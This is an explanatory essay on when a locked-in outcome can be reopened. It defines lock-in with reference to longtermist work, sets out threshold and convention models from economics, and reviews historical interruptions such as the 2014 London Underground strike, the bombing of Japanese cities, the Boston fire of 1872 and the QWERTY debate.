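# Windows for correcting lock-in: when can a locked-in outcome be reopened?

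## What does it mean for an outcome to be locked in, and what would count as reopening it?

Lock-in is a point after which some important feature of the future is very likely to stay within a much narrower range than before. The feature can be as small as the layout of a keyboard or as large as a country's form of government. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the fairly harmless example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and has been the most widely used layout for nearly 140 years. Longtermists, who hold that how present actions affect the far future matters a great deal, worry about more harmful cases, including a world order that keeps the same rulers or the same values for as long as civilisation lasts.

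Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, the dependence of a later outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. It usually results from positive feedback. As more typists learned QWERTY, manufacturers had more reason to build QWERTY machines, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. *Path Dependence* offers a general formula for such processes and places lock-in at their final stage, when the feedback has run long enough to stabilise the system. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of the environmental risks of AI, a past choice creates path dependence if it makes a later option costlier and lock-in if it makes that option unavailable.

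Entrenched arrangements sometimes stop working for a while, as when a ruler dies, a foreign army occupies the country, or a strike shuts the railway. An interruption is a limited time in which the incumbent (whoever or whatever keeps the arrangement in place) cannot enforce or reproduce it. A challenger, meaning anyone who would change the arrangement if they could, may then get a chance that ordinary times do not offer. Whether such chances are useful is mostly an empirical question, but the terms need to be defined first.

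### The puzzle, and three definitions

Under some definitions, an outcome that people can reopen was never locked in. *Value lock-in*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered", which leaves no room for windows. The philosopher Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three ways in which humanity could get locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A dystopia that two weeks of confusion in the capital could end would not count as unrecoverable on this wording.

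Ord's own account of lock-in is slightly weaker. It happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This defines lock-in by ability, and Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman object to that in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how advanced AI could make institutions last, published by the research organisation Forethought. Applying the definition requires specifying whose abilities count and what options they have. For example, the officials of a political order, human or artificial, might be born or built to dislike some change. Nobody would stop them from making it, but they never would. It is hard to say whether the change is possible, which is why the three do not use the definition.

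Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define irreversibility by ability, but they specify whose. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group can reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has by the time the change has occurred. That is a strict standard, but what a group can do with its resources depends on the obstacles it faces. A movement that could not take the capital while a dictator was alive may be able to in the week after his death, with the same members and money. So even under a definition based on ability, a change that was "almost impossible" to reverse can become reversible for a time.

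Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in using probability instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction would count as lock-in, and so would independent groups scattering into space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently infeasible. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but, after long reflection, probably won't.

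In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. The phrase "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, which leaves out rulers who could change their views and alter course but will instead keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely. MacAskill regards this as one of the central cases. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work either, because it leaves out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, or one that changes its government many times while following a course that one early event had largely fixed.

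His preferred idea, persistent path-dependence, describes an effect that could easily not have occurred, that lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and that changes the expected value of the future. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path dependence, because there is no set threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction.

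The time scale in these definitions is enormous. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for things that stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and counts change over decades, centuries or even millennia as its opposite. By that standard, no regime that has fallen was locked in, so history contains no examples of reopening. Letting the period vary is more useful. A dictatorship that defeats every ordinary attempt to change it for forty years was locked in over those forty years, though its eventual fall may be only weak evidence about arrangements built to last a million.

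### Stable against what?

Stability is always stability against something, which resolves the puzzle. Finnveden and colleagues remark in passing that an institution's values might depend on some people's decisions and be changeable in no other way, in which case the institution is stable against everything except those decisions. MacAskill's stubborn rulers fit this description. Their order may be secure against their subjects, but it has no protection if the rulers change their minds.

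The same thing happens without any rulers. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulates a population of adopters who choose between rival technologies. Once one technology has locked in, a new technology that shifts consumers' natural inclinations does not bring about a transition, but structural changes in the network of adopters can. Someone who had tried only better products would have wrongly concluded that the lock-in was unbreakable.

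An arrangement can be locked in and still be worth challenging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a one in ten chance of being interrupted over the next century, and that challengers would succeed in one interruption out of five. Leaving aside other routes of change, the chance that it ends is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, so an observer would put its survival at 98 per cent and call it locked in. But once an interruption has begun, challengers have a one in five chance of success, which is the relevant figure for deciding what to do then.

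Part of the puzzle remains. If the two figures are 0.9 and 0.8, the arrangement has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting the century, so it was not locked in. If a feature is locked in, then either interruptions are rare, or challengers can seldom use them, or the challengers who win usually leave the feature as it was, as when a new dictator keeps the dictatorship. A deeply locked-in arrangement is therefore unlikely to be easy to reopen.

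### Interruption, erosion and authorised change

Interruption is only one way an entrenched arrangement can end, and an everyday example helps distinguish the others. A choir has rehearsed on Tuesday evenings for twenty years. Its committee has a standing booking at the parish hall, and the singers have arranged their shifts, childcare and other clubs around Tuesdays. Several would prefer another day, but none of them can switch alone, and every proposed alternative conflicts with someone's other commitments.

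If a roof leak closes the hall for eight weeks, that is an interruption, because the closure is temporary and the committee intends to return.

Suppose instead that the roof holds, but over ten years the younger singers drift away to a Sunday choir across town until too few remain for a concert. This is erosion, and *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) models something like it. In the model, lock-in arises when two "selection environments", such as a market and a technology, evolve together and reinforce each other, and it wears away as a new technology spreads faster. Pressure from a third environment, such as political decisions, can also open it. Erosion can end an arrangement as surely as a shock can, but it doesn't create a brief interruption before the incumbent recovers, so nobody has to hurry.

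The choir's annual meeting might instead vote, under the choir's own rules, to move to Thursdays. This is authorised change, made through the old arrangement itself. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. When legislators amend a constitution by its own procedure, it is working as its drafters intended and has not been interrupted.

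Real cases mix the three. Ten years of complaints about Tuesdays make it more likely that eight weeks without a hall will matter, and a choir that has lost its hall may still hold a vote. The distinction is still useful because evidence about one kind may not apply to another. When a regime falls after decades of decay, we learn little about what a sudden eight-week gap would have done to it in its prime.

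### What can come out of an interruption

The choir met on Thursdays before it settled on Tuesdays. If the singers use the hall's closure to go back to Thursdays, that is a reversal, because they have undone the lock-in by returning to what came before it. If they switch to Sunday afternoons, which they have never tried, that is a replacement. If they return to Tuesdays when the hall reopens, that is a restoration, even if they enjoyed meeting on Sundays for eight weeks in between.

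Re-entrenchment can follow either a reversal or a replacement. Suppose the singer who organised the choir's Sunday rehearsals signs a five-year lease on a school gym, and two members who work at weekends leave. Sundays are now as hard to change as Tuesdays were. Whoever prevails while an outcome is open can lock in a new arrangement, which may not be better than the old one.

A locked-in outcome is reopened when alternatives whose probability had become negligible get a real chance again, even if no one can reverse what has happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer electricity as something that societies could no longer give up without catastrophic loss of life, and nuclear weapons as a technology that militaries cannot now forget. No interruption will bring back the world before 1945, but one might still let people replace the rules about who holds such weapons. However dramatic an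 interruption looks at the time, it does not count as reopening if the locked-in outcome is certain to return.

### Three conditions for a usable window

A usable window is an interruption in which some challenger can make a change that sustains itself before the incumbent recovers. That takes three things:

1. The interruption disables what actually holds the arrangement up.
2. Someone who wants a change is free to act and able to.
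3. Their change comes to sustain itself before the incumbent recovers.

These three conditions organise everything that follows.

An interruption often leaves in place whatever kept an outcome locked in, without anyone noticing. If a leak closes the building where a group meets on Tuesdays and the committee rents the school next door for the same evening, the arrangement survives, because it depended on forty people keeping Tuesdays free. *Changing the Game* (2026), a game theory paper, makes a similar point. When people inherit an equilibrium, a pattern that nobody gains by abandoning alone, and it survives an intervention, that may be enough to keep them following it. So it matters whether the intervention removes the action that supports the old pattern or only adds an alternative. The paper acknowledges that adding an alternative sometimes works better, and cites Zelle, an American payment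 service introduced within an institution that its users already relied on.

The second condition rules out interruptions that leave everyone unable to act. An epidemic that closes the hall and also keeps the singers in bed doesn't help the Sunday faction. Someone also needs the list of members' telephone numbers, which the committee usually has.

Third, the singers must have rearranged their childcare around Sundays before the roofers finish, or they will go back to the hall. This condition is in tension with the worry about re-entrenchment, since a change that sustains itself is already somewhat entrenched. But a challenger who refuses on principle to entrench anything may end up returning control of the evening to the committee.

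A window can be usable even if nobody uses it. Unused windows leave few traces, so anyone who studies only the successful ones will learn what success looks like but very little about how often it was possible.

Political scientists have worked with similar ideas for some time. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, by Capoccia and Kelemen, describes a common model in which long periods of institutional stability are punctuated by brief phases of flux, when more dramatic change is possible. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, divides the causes at work in such a phase into permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, and productive conditions, which act while the constraints are loose and make cases diverge. The divergence marks a critical juncture only if something reinforces it after the juncture closes. The three conditions closely match this account,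 but they add an incumbent who is trying to come back and a question that one can ask before knowing the outcome.

No single work seems to be devoted to reopening locked-in outcomes in general. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff come closest, for technologies, and they observed in 2009 that hardly anyone had modelled break-out. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) also explores break-outs, but only for organisations. On the longtermist side, the founder of Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, writes in *Here Are The Pathways* that research on the risk is neglected. The group's series of posts, *Lock-In*, covers definitions, threat models and ways to reduce the risk. An account of a usable window therefore has to combine longtermist work on the stakes, models of path dependence for the mechanism, and studies of particular deaths, occupations, strikes and fires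 for nearly all of the evidence.

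## When does a brief shock change a system for good, and when does the system return to its old state?

Whether a change made during an interruption can sustain itself afterwards depends on how people respond to one another's choices. Economists have studied this with models of technologies and conventions. In these models, a brief shock has a lasting effect if it pushes the system past a threshold, and otherwise the system drifts back to its old state.

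### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns when each user benefits more from it as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better to begin with, but the more drivers keep left, the safer it is to keep left. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. The island therefore has two stable states, everyone on the left and everyone on the right, and in either state a small payment would not persuade a single driver to switch sides.

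Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so its advantage shrinks as more of it is built. Chance events average out, and the market settles at one predictable split between technologies.

In Arthur's formal model, adopters arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep what they chose. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's favourite is worth 10 to them and the other technology 8, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But if A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, they add more than 2 to its value relative to B, so even people who prefer B choose A and the lead only grows. The same happens if B gets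 that far ahead. With these numbers, one of the technologies locks in after about 440 adopters on average.

Now suppose that A won long ago, leads by 1,000, and becomes unavailable for a while. Each newcomer takes B, which shrinks A's lead by one. About 980 newcomers must take B before anyone would choose it with A available again. If A returns sooner, the next newcomer chooses A. Since A's lead grows every year, an interruption that would have been long enough soon after lock-in may be far too short a decade later.

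*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the argument, concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change a locked-in outcome, and that people's expectations about what later adopters will choose can make the lock-in worse.

### A threshold between two conventions

People can often abandon what they chose earlier, which changes the calculation. For example, each person in a town might carry only one of two phone apps for paying others. When two people meet to trade, each gains 2 if both use the old app and 3 if both use the new one. If their apps differ, the trade fails and they gain nothing.

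Let p be the share of the town on the new app, and suppose that people meet at random. Someone on the new app gains 3p per meeting on average, and someone on the old app gains 2(1 − p). Switching to the new app pays when

3p > 2(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.4.

If a shock moves 30 per cent of the town to the new app, those people earn 0.9 per meeting while everyone else earns 1.4, so they switch back. If it moves 45 per cent, they earn 1.35 while everyone else earns 1.1, so the rest of the town switches too.

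A basin of attraction is the set of states from which a system moves to the same stable state. The old app's basin covers every state in which the new app's share is below 0.4, and the new app's basin covers every state in which it is above 0.4. A shock's lasting effect depends only on which side of this threshold it leaves the town, so a shock that moves 39 per cent of people to the new app has no more lasting effect than one that moves 5 per cent.

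The town also shows hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone. Suppose the new app's owner pays users a bonus for every meeting, even when the trade fails. While everyone is on the old app, nobody switches for a bonus of 1.9, because a lone switcher would give up 2 to get it. At 2.1, everyone switches. If the owner then cancels the bonus, nobody goes back, because everyone now earns 3 from the new app. To reverse the change, the old app's owner would have to offer a bonus of more than 3.

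### How long the interruption must last

Shocks usually take time to move people. Suppose that the old app's servers fail and that, on each day of the outage, 5 per cent of those still on the old app install the new one. After n days the share on the new app is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.370 after nine days and 0.401 after ten. The town returns to the old app if the servers come back after nine days, but not if they come back after ten.

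The required length depends on the payoffs and on the rate of switching:

| Case | Threshold share | Days of outage needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 | 10 |
| New app pays 6 instead of 3 | 0.25 | 6 |
| New app pays only 1 | 0.67 | 22 |
| Only 2 per cent switch each day | 0.40 | 26 |

In the third row, the new app is worse than the old one, but a 22-day outage still leads users to adopt it permanently. A better alternative needs less time, but the mechanism does not otherwise favour improvements.

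Short interruptions can also add up if they come close together. Suppose that the servers return after nine days and 5 per cent of the new app's users go back each day. Five days later, 29 per cent of the town is still on the new app, and a second outage would take the town past the threshold in only four days. If the second outage came a year later, almost no one would still be on the new app, so it would have to last longer.

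Real switching is less regular than this, and nobody in the town would know the threshold to the nearest day. On the tenth day, the payoff per meeting is 1.204 for the new app and 1.197 for the old one, and no shopkeeper would notice the difference. So if the window is only just long enough, the outcome would depend on chance for some time.

### Waiting for an accident

A population could also cross the threshold without an interruption, if enough people deviated at about the same time. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models people who choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others have done, and who occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically follows one convention almost all the time over the long run. Game theorists call that convention stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) analysed a similar model.

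*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) works out how long such changes take. It uses the radius of a basin, which *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) defines as the smallest number of mistakes that can take the system out of the basin. If each mistake has a small probability ε and the radius is R, the expected wait grows in proportion to 1/εᴿ, so each additional mistake required multiplies the wait by roughly 1/ε.

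*Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models* (Levine and Modica, 2016) has a five-player example that illustrates how long a convention can last when players occasionally choose at random. Players get a payoff of 2 for matching on the good convention, 1 for matching on the bad one, and 0 for a mismatch. In each period one player reconsiders and usually picks the best reply, but with probability ε picks at random. It takes two mistakes to leave the bad convention and three to leave the good one. If ε is 1 in 100, the paper's transition probabilities imply an average wait of about 17,000 periods to get from bad to good, and about 3.4 million to get back. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the waits are about 1.7 million and 3.3 billion periods.

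When the threshold is a share of the population, larger groups take much longer to reach it by chance. Suppose that each user of the old payment app has a 1 in 100 chance of trying the new one on any given day, independently of everyone else. In a group of five, three must try it on the same day, which happens about once in 280 years. In a group of ten, five must, which happens less than once in 100,000 years. For a hundred people, the chance on any one day is about 1 in 10⁵⁴, so the expected wait is longer than even the spans in models of the very long-run future.

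Interruptions matter mainly because they break the assumption behind the long waits, which is that people deviate independently. An outage gives everyone the same reason to switch in the same week.

Levine and Modica also describe how a change happens. The system leaves the old convention and falls back many times before a final, quick move. The population could easily slide back at each point on the way out, so a slow crossing would almost certainly fail. One would therefore expect a long record of failed attempts before a successful one, and that record is of little use in predicting whether the next attempt will work.

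Ellison found that change is faster when it can happen in small steps between intermediate steady states instead of one big move. Suppose a change needs six mistakes in a single jump, and the mistake rate ε is 1 in 100. The wait is then on the order of a trillion periods. If there is a stable state halfway, so that each half needs only three mistakes, the wait falls to the order of a million periods. A window too short for the whole change may therefore still give challengers time to reach a halfway state that survives until the next window. This requires the halfway state to be stable, and half-finished reforms often are not.

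Levine and Modica apply the same method to hegemonies, in which one society controls all the land. Stronger hegemonies last longer. They are most likely to be overthrown by what Levine and Modica call zealots, a society that can muster more power than any stable rival because it ignores its members' incentives. For the same reason, zealots cannot hold the land they win, and any stable society, including the old hegemon, can take it from them. This depends on the assumption that unstable societies can be the strongest, which the two economists defend as reasonable but do not test here. If it holds, those who overthrow a hegemony may have little influence over what replaces it.

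Norman reports two criticisms of these models. The waits are implausibly long when mistakes are as rare as the results require, and the results depend on how people make mistakes. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that if the rate of mistakes can vary between states, a suitable choice of rates can make almost any stable convention the long-run winner. A narrow basin can be hard to leave if people inside it rarely deviate, for example because the government jails anyone who uses a different app. The prediction of which convention wins in the long run is therefore weak. The steep growth in waiting times is more robust, provided that deviations are rare and independent. Norman also confirms that going step by step remains the most probable route when mistake rates vary.

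### Why people with temporary power want lasting institutions

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models people who plan ahead, unlike the earlier models. A rich elite rules a poor majority that can threaten a revolution. The threat is serious only at certain times, such as during a recession, when the poor have less to lose from an upheaval. The elite would like to buy them off with money, but it cannot commit to paying after the recession, when the threat has passed. The poor know this, so they demand the vote, which gives them a say over taxes in later years as well.

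In an invented example, a movement is looking ahead over 20 years and could overthrow the rulers in the first. A revolution would be worth 60 to it in total, after subtracting the destruction. The rulers will pay it 10 in any year when it is strong and nothing in other years. If the movement expects to be strong every year, the payments total 200, and it has no reason to revolt or to ask for anything else. If it expects to be strong in only one later year out of ten, they total 10 + 19 × 0.1 × 10 = 29, and it prefers to revolt. The rulers can prevent this by offering the vote. If the vote is worth 4 a year to the movement whether or not it is strong, the total is 80, and the movement accepts.

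Oddly, a movement gets an institution instead of money when its strength is brief rather than lasting. With these numbers, promises of money are no longer enough when the movement expects to be strong in fewer than about one in four later years.

The theory implies that challengers who expect to lose their power soon should use a window less for immediate gains, such as higher wages or the release of prisoners, and more to secure influence over later decisions through seats, votes, courts and control of the police. This also makes re-entrenchment likely, because challengers with bad aims have just as much reason to make their changes last. The same reasoning applies to the old elite. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a recession can give the rich a chance to mount a coup against a democracy, and voters cannot stop them by promising low taxes, because that promise would also lapse once the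 danger had passed. Very unequal societies may therefore alternate between democracy and elite rule.

An institution may be only another promise, since the rulers could cancel the elections once the movement is weak again. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the elite would lose something by staging a coup, so it attempts one only when conditions favour it. That is plausible for a democracy in which parties, officials and tax offices have already adjusted to the vote, but much less so for a decree that is nine days old. In the payment example, the law would have to move enough people past the threshold before the old app came back. The theory explains why people want durable change more when their power is brief, but having less time also makes them less able to build it.

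### What the models leave out

The most serious omission from these models is an incumbent who prepares for interruptions. Arthur deliberately excludes strategic manipulation by assuming that the competing technologies are open to everyone and that nobody can influence the race. In the models of conventions, nobody owns the convention. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite bargains and plans coups, but it does not use the good years to protect itself from the next recession.

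A company that ran the old payment app would try to limit the outage, for example by keeping spare servers so that it could restore service on the ninth day. It could also announce a return date so that fewer people switched. If that cut the daily rate of switching from 5 to 2 per cent, the outage would have to last 26 days to change the system for good. If the company also got the town to fine users of the new app 1 per meeting once service resumed, the threshold would rise to 0.6 and the outage would have to last 46 days. A political incumbent has similar tools, including a named successor, a reserve force, and a reputation for punishing people who changed sides too early.

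Challengers can also plan. An organised group that persuaded 41 per cent of the town to switch on the same morning would not need an outage, and laboratory experiments on tipping test how large such a group has to be. The group could also concentrate its efforts in one area. The town's 0.4 threshold assumes that everyone meets everyone else equally often, but most people deal mainly with their neighbours. If the 30 per cent who switched all traded on the same few streets, they would mostly meet each other, and they could keep the new app while the rest of the town kept the old one. Levine and Modica note that populations settle much faster when people interact only with neighbours.

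The calculation is less reliable when both sides plan ahead, and planning probably favours the incumbent, who can prepare openly for years while challengers often have to organise in secret. Ten days is better read as the time needed against an incumbent who only repairs the servers.

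## What happened when entrenched technologies, habits and cities were interrupted?

Strikes, fires and bombing campaigns interrupt what people usually do, and economists have measured what people did once they could go back to it. The cases below come close to the simplest situation in the models, in which the old arrangement is interrupted for a while and nobody makes a special effort to save it.

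### Two days without the usual train

On the evening of 4 February 2014, London Underground workers began a 48-hour strike over a plan to close ticket offices and cut jobs. The strike shut 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. By the morning of Friday 7 February, every station was open again. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used records from Oyster cards, the rechargeable cards most passengers travelled with, to see whether commuters returned to their old routes.

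The three economists kept only regular commuters, who had travelled during the morning rush hour on every ordinary working day between 19 January and 15 February and on at least one strike day. This left 18,113 people. They identified each person's usual entry and exit stations. Because some people change routes in any fortnight, they then compared commuters who had left their usual journey during the strike with those who had kept to it. After the strike, use of the usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among those who had left it than among the others.

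The result is easier to interpret for the 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey on all ten mornings of the pre-strike sample. On 14 February, the last working day in the data, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those the strike had displaced than among the rest. The University of Cambridge summarised this as about one in 20 affected commuters staying with a new route.

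That figure may be too high. Commuters who left their usual route during the strike had partly chosen to, and they may have been more willing to change anyway. The gap is 2.6 points if "affected" instead means that a commuter's usual entry or exit station closed, which commuters did not choose. That estimate is probably too low, because it misses everyone who lost a connecting station. Definitions based on unusual journey times give 1.2 to 2.8 points. The data also end a week after the strike, so they can't show that anyone changed permanently. However, some commuters alternated between two routes for several days before settling on the new one, which suggests they chose it deliberately.

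One reason they had not found the better route before is the Underground map, which shows the order of stations but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, but many people still pay to take the train between them. In most of the tests by Larcom and colleagues, displaced commuters were more likely to change routes if they lived in or travelled to an area that the map distorts more. There is weaker evidence that people on slow lines were also more likely to change. Displaced commuters saved an average of about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey, counting the large majority who went back to their old route.

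Larcom and colleagues conclude that people experiment too little. They estimate that a commuter who searched optimally would have left the best alternative route untried only if a one-day trial cost more than £380, which they find implausible. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they are slightly more cautious and reject only the idea that search costs (the trouble of trying other routes) alone explain the behaviour. They also calculate that the time saved outweighed the delays, assuming that people keep their new routes for four years.

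All three conditions for a usable window held here. The strike stopped commuters from making their usual journeys, the stations still open let them try other routes, and they kept what they had learned when the trains came back. If the strike had closed the whole network, they would have learned nothing about other Underground routes. But each commuter could switch without waiting for others to do the same, so two days could be enough for them and still be too short for a payment app, which people adopt only if enough others use it.

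### Bombed cities that recovered

Cities are more like the payment app, because firms want to be near workers and workers want to be near firms. If a city owes its size mainly to an early lead, destroying half of it might let a rival overtake it for good. Davis and Weinstein tested this in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), using the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War. Their sample covers 303 cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925. The bombers targeted 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings, while about 80 per cent of the sample escaped almost untouched.

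Davis and Weinstein isolated the part of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain, then tested how it related to growth after 1947. A coefficient of 0 would mean the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean they were fully reversed. The estimate for growth up to 1960 was −1.05. Bombed cities might have been growing faster even before the war, and allowing for that changes the estimate to −0.76, or about three-quarters of a full recovery. By 1965 the adjusted estimate was −1.03, which means the typical city had regained its relative size in less than 20 years.

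Returning refugees could account for much of the recovery in most bombed cities, because deaths were only a small share of the population. The recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is harder to explain this way, because the bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer. Government reconstruction money doesn't explain the recovery, since it accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55 to 96 per cent growth in the most heavily damaged cities.

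A follow-up paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), examined what the cities produced as well as how many people lived there. It used data on eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found no support for the idea that a large shock moves a city to a different stable state. Cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

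The two economists mainly attribute the recovery to the sites themselves. A river, a coast or a wide plain is as useful after a bombing as before. If that is right, the cities had only one stable pattern to return to, so they were not locked in in the relevant sense. But the railways and roads also survived largely intact, former residents still had family and friends in their old cities, and people could expect others to return. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later study of individual blocks in Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years, and that the site's observed characteristics do not explain this.

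On either reading, the bombing did not disable what maintained the pattern. Hiroshima and Nagasaki both had neighbours of similar size where people could have gone, but nobody organised a lasting move to them.

### Roman towns and a German airport

A much longer interruption did move towns. When the Western Roman Empire collapsed, town life ended for a time in Britain but continued in France. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014) found that medieval towns were more often on Roman sites in France than in Britain, and the difference persists today. The blogger gaddeswarup (2017), in *stickiness of cities*, quotes a discussion of the study which says that 16 of France's 20 largest cities are on or near a Roman town, compared with only 2 of Britain's 20.

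The new British sites had better access to navigable water. *Resetting the urban network*, the published version, links such access to faster town growth between 1200 and 1800. In 1700, according to the discussion that gaddeswarup quotes, 87 per cent of Britain's town dwellers lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 56 per cent of France's. Some of that gap is due to geography, since nowhere in Britain is much more than 110 kilometres from the coast. The movement of towns away from Roman sites is stronger evidence, but it comes from two countries that differed in many other ways.

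In Britain, the collapse removed the army, officials and trade that had supported the Roman towns, and no one returned to restore the Roman network. Later settlers could choose new sites, and once a port had merchants and a market, it attracted more of both. In Gaul, bishops generally stayed in the old towns, which preserved some of the reasons for living there. French towns then remained on poorer sites, even while people spent huge sums on canals. Britain's towns ended up in better locations, but the collapse did enormous harm, and the people who lived through it never saw the benefit.

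Before the Second World War, Germany's main air hub was in Berlin. After the war, West Berlin became an enclave inside East Germany, and until 1990 only airlines from the three Western Allies could fly between it and West Germany. The hub moved to Frankfurt. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, found no evidence that reunification brought it back to Berlin. They argue that the evidence points to a shift from one stable state to another, rather than to a change in the two cities' underlying advantages, which could have produced the same outcome.

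Germany's division gave Frankfurt about 45 years to build an airport and a network of connecting flights while Berlin could not compete normally. Reunification removed the reason the air hub had moved from Berlin to Frankfurt, but it did not disrupt Frankfurt's airport or network. An airline that already used Frankfurt to connect with other airlines had no reason to leave on its own. So ending the conditions that created a lock-in may do nothing to reopen it. The case shows that Berlin did not regain its earlier position automatically, but it provides no evidence that either city was the better choice.

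### The Boston fire of 1872

In November 1872, a fire devastated 65 acres of Boston's commercial district (*The Great Boston Fire of 1872 and the Construction of Historical Memory*, 2026). The city was growing and its businesses lacked modern premises, but property owners had been slow to replace old buildings. According to Chicago Booth's *What can natural disasters teach us about economic development*, property prices were rising anyway, so owners saw no urgent need to spend money on improvements.

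Hornbeck and Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, explain the delay in rebuilding partly by spillovers between neighbours. A new building makes the surrounding plots more valuable, but its owner doesn't collect that gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old building is worth 6 to its owner. A new one costs 10 and is worth 12 among old neighbours or 18 among new ones. An owner who rebuilds alone nets 2, which is less than 6, so the old building stays. Once the neighbours have all rebuilt, the owner would net 8 and so rebuilds too.

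After a fire, an owner has no old building left to keep, so they gain 2 by building even if the neighbours don't. Once many owners have built, those across the street whose old buildings survived can gain by replacing theirs too. Consistent with this, land values rose substantially both on burned plots and on nearby plots that had not burned.

The American Economic Association's (2017) summary of the study reports that buildings in the affected area were worth 67 per cent more in 1882 than they would have been without the fire. That figure overstates the benefit, because owners had to pay for the new buildings. Land values are a better guide. Hornbeck and Keniston found that the rise in land values reflected gains comparable to the previous value of the buildings that burned, so the gain from rebuilding together roughly matched the loss of the buildings, not counting the deaths and disruption.

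The fire removed the old buildings, the owners were free to rebuild, and each new building gave the next owner more reason to do the same. The old street plan largely survived, however, because the landowners still had their property rights and mostly refused when the city tried to take land for wider streets. The fire therefore opened a window for modern warehouses but mostly not for a new street plan.

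### Was the old arrangement worse?

Reopening an entrenched choice is worthwhile only if something better is available. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an inferior technology that became dominant, though its inferiority is disputed.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that an early lead had entrenched the QWERTY keyboard layout, partly because retraining a typist cost more than altering a machine. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the Dvorak layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

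Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found that the Navy study had serious flaws and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed about a month of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a comparison group that received extra training on QWERTY. Other studies found an advantage of only a few per cent for Dvorak's layout.

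Liebowitz and Margolis make the more convincing case about the loss from using QWERTY, which they argue is small. Their evidence shows that a technology's persistence alone is poor evidence of a mistake. QWERTY could still be hard to displace, because a typist who wanted to switch would find QWERTY keyboards almost everywhere. If every QWERTY keyboard disappeared for a year, typists might adopt another layout permanently and gain almost nothing.

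The other cases differ a lot in this respect. London commuters who kept using a new route had tried both and could have gone back, which is good evidence that they preferred the new one. Boston's land prices are also fairly direct evidence of a gain. Japan's cities may have returned to their old pattern because it suited them.

### Leaving a technology without an interruption

Markets sometimes abandon an entrenched technology that never stops working. Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén, in *Escaping Lock-in* (1996), studied the prospects of the electric car, which had lost to the petrol car early in the twentieth century. They listed six things that can help a market escape:

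- a crisis in the existing technology
- regulation
- a technological breakthrough that lowers costs, or that people expect to lower them
- changes in taste
- niche markets
- new scientific results

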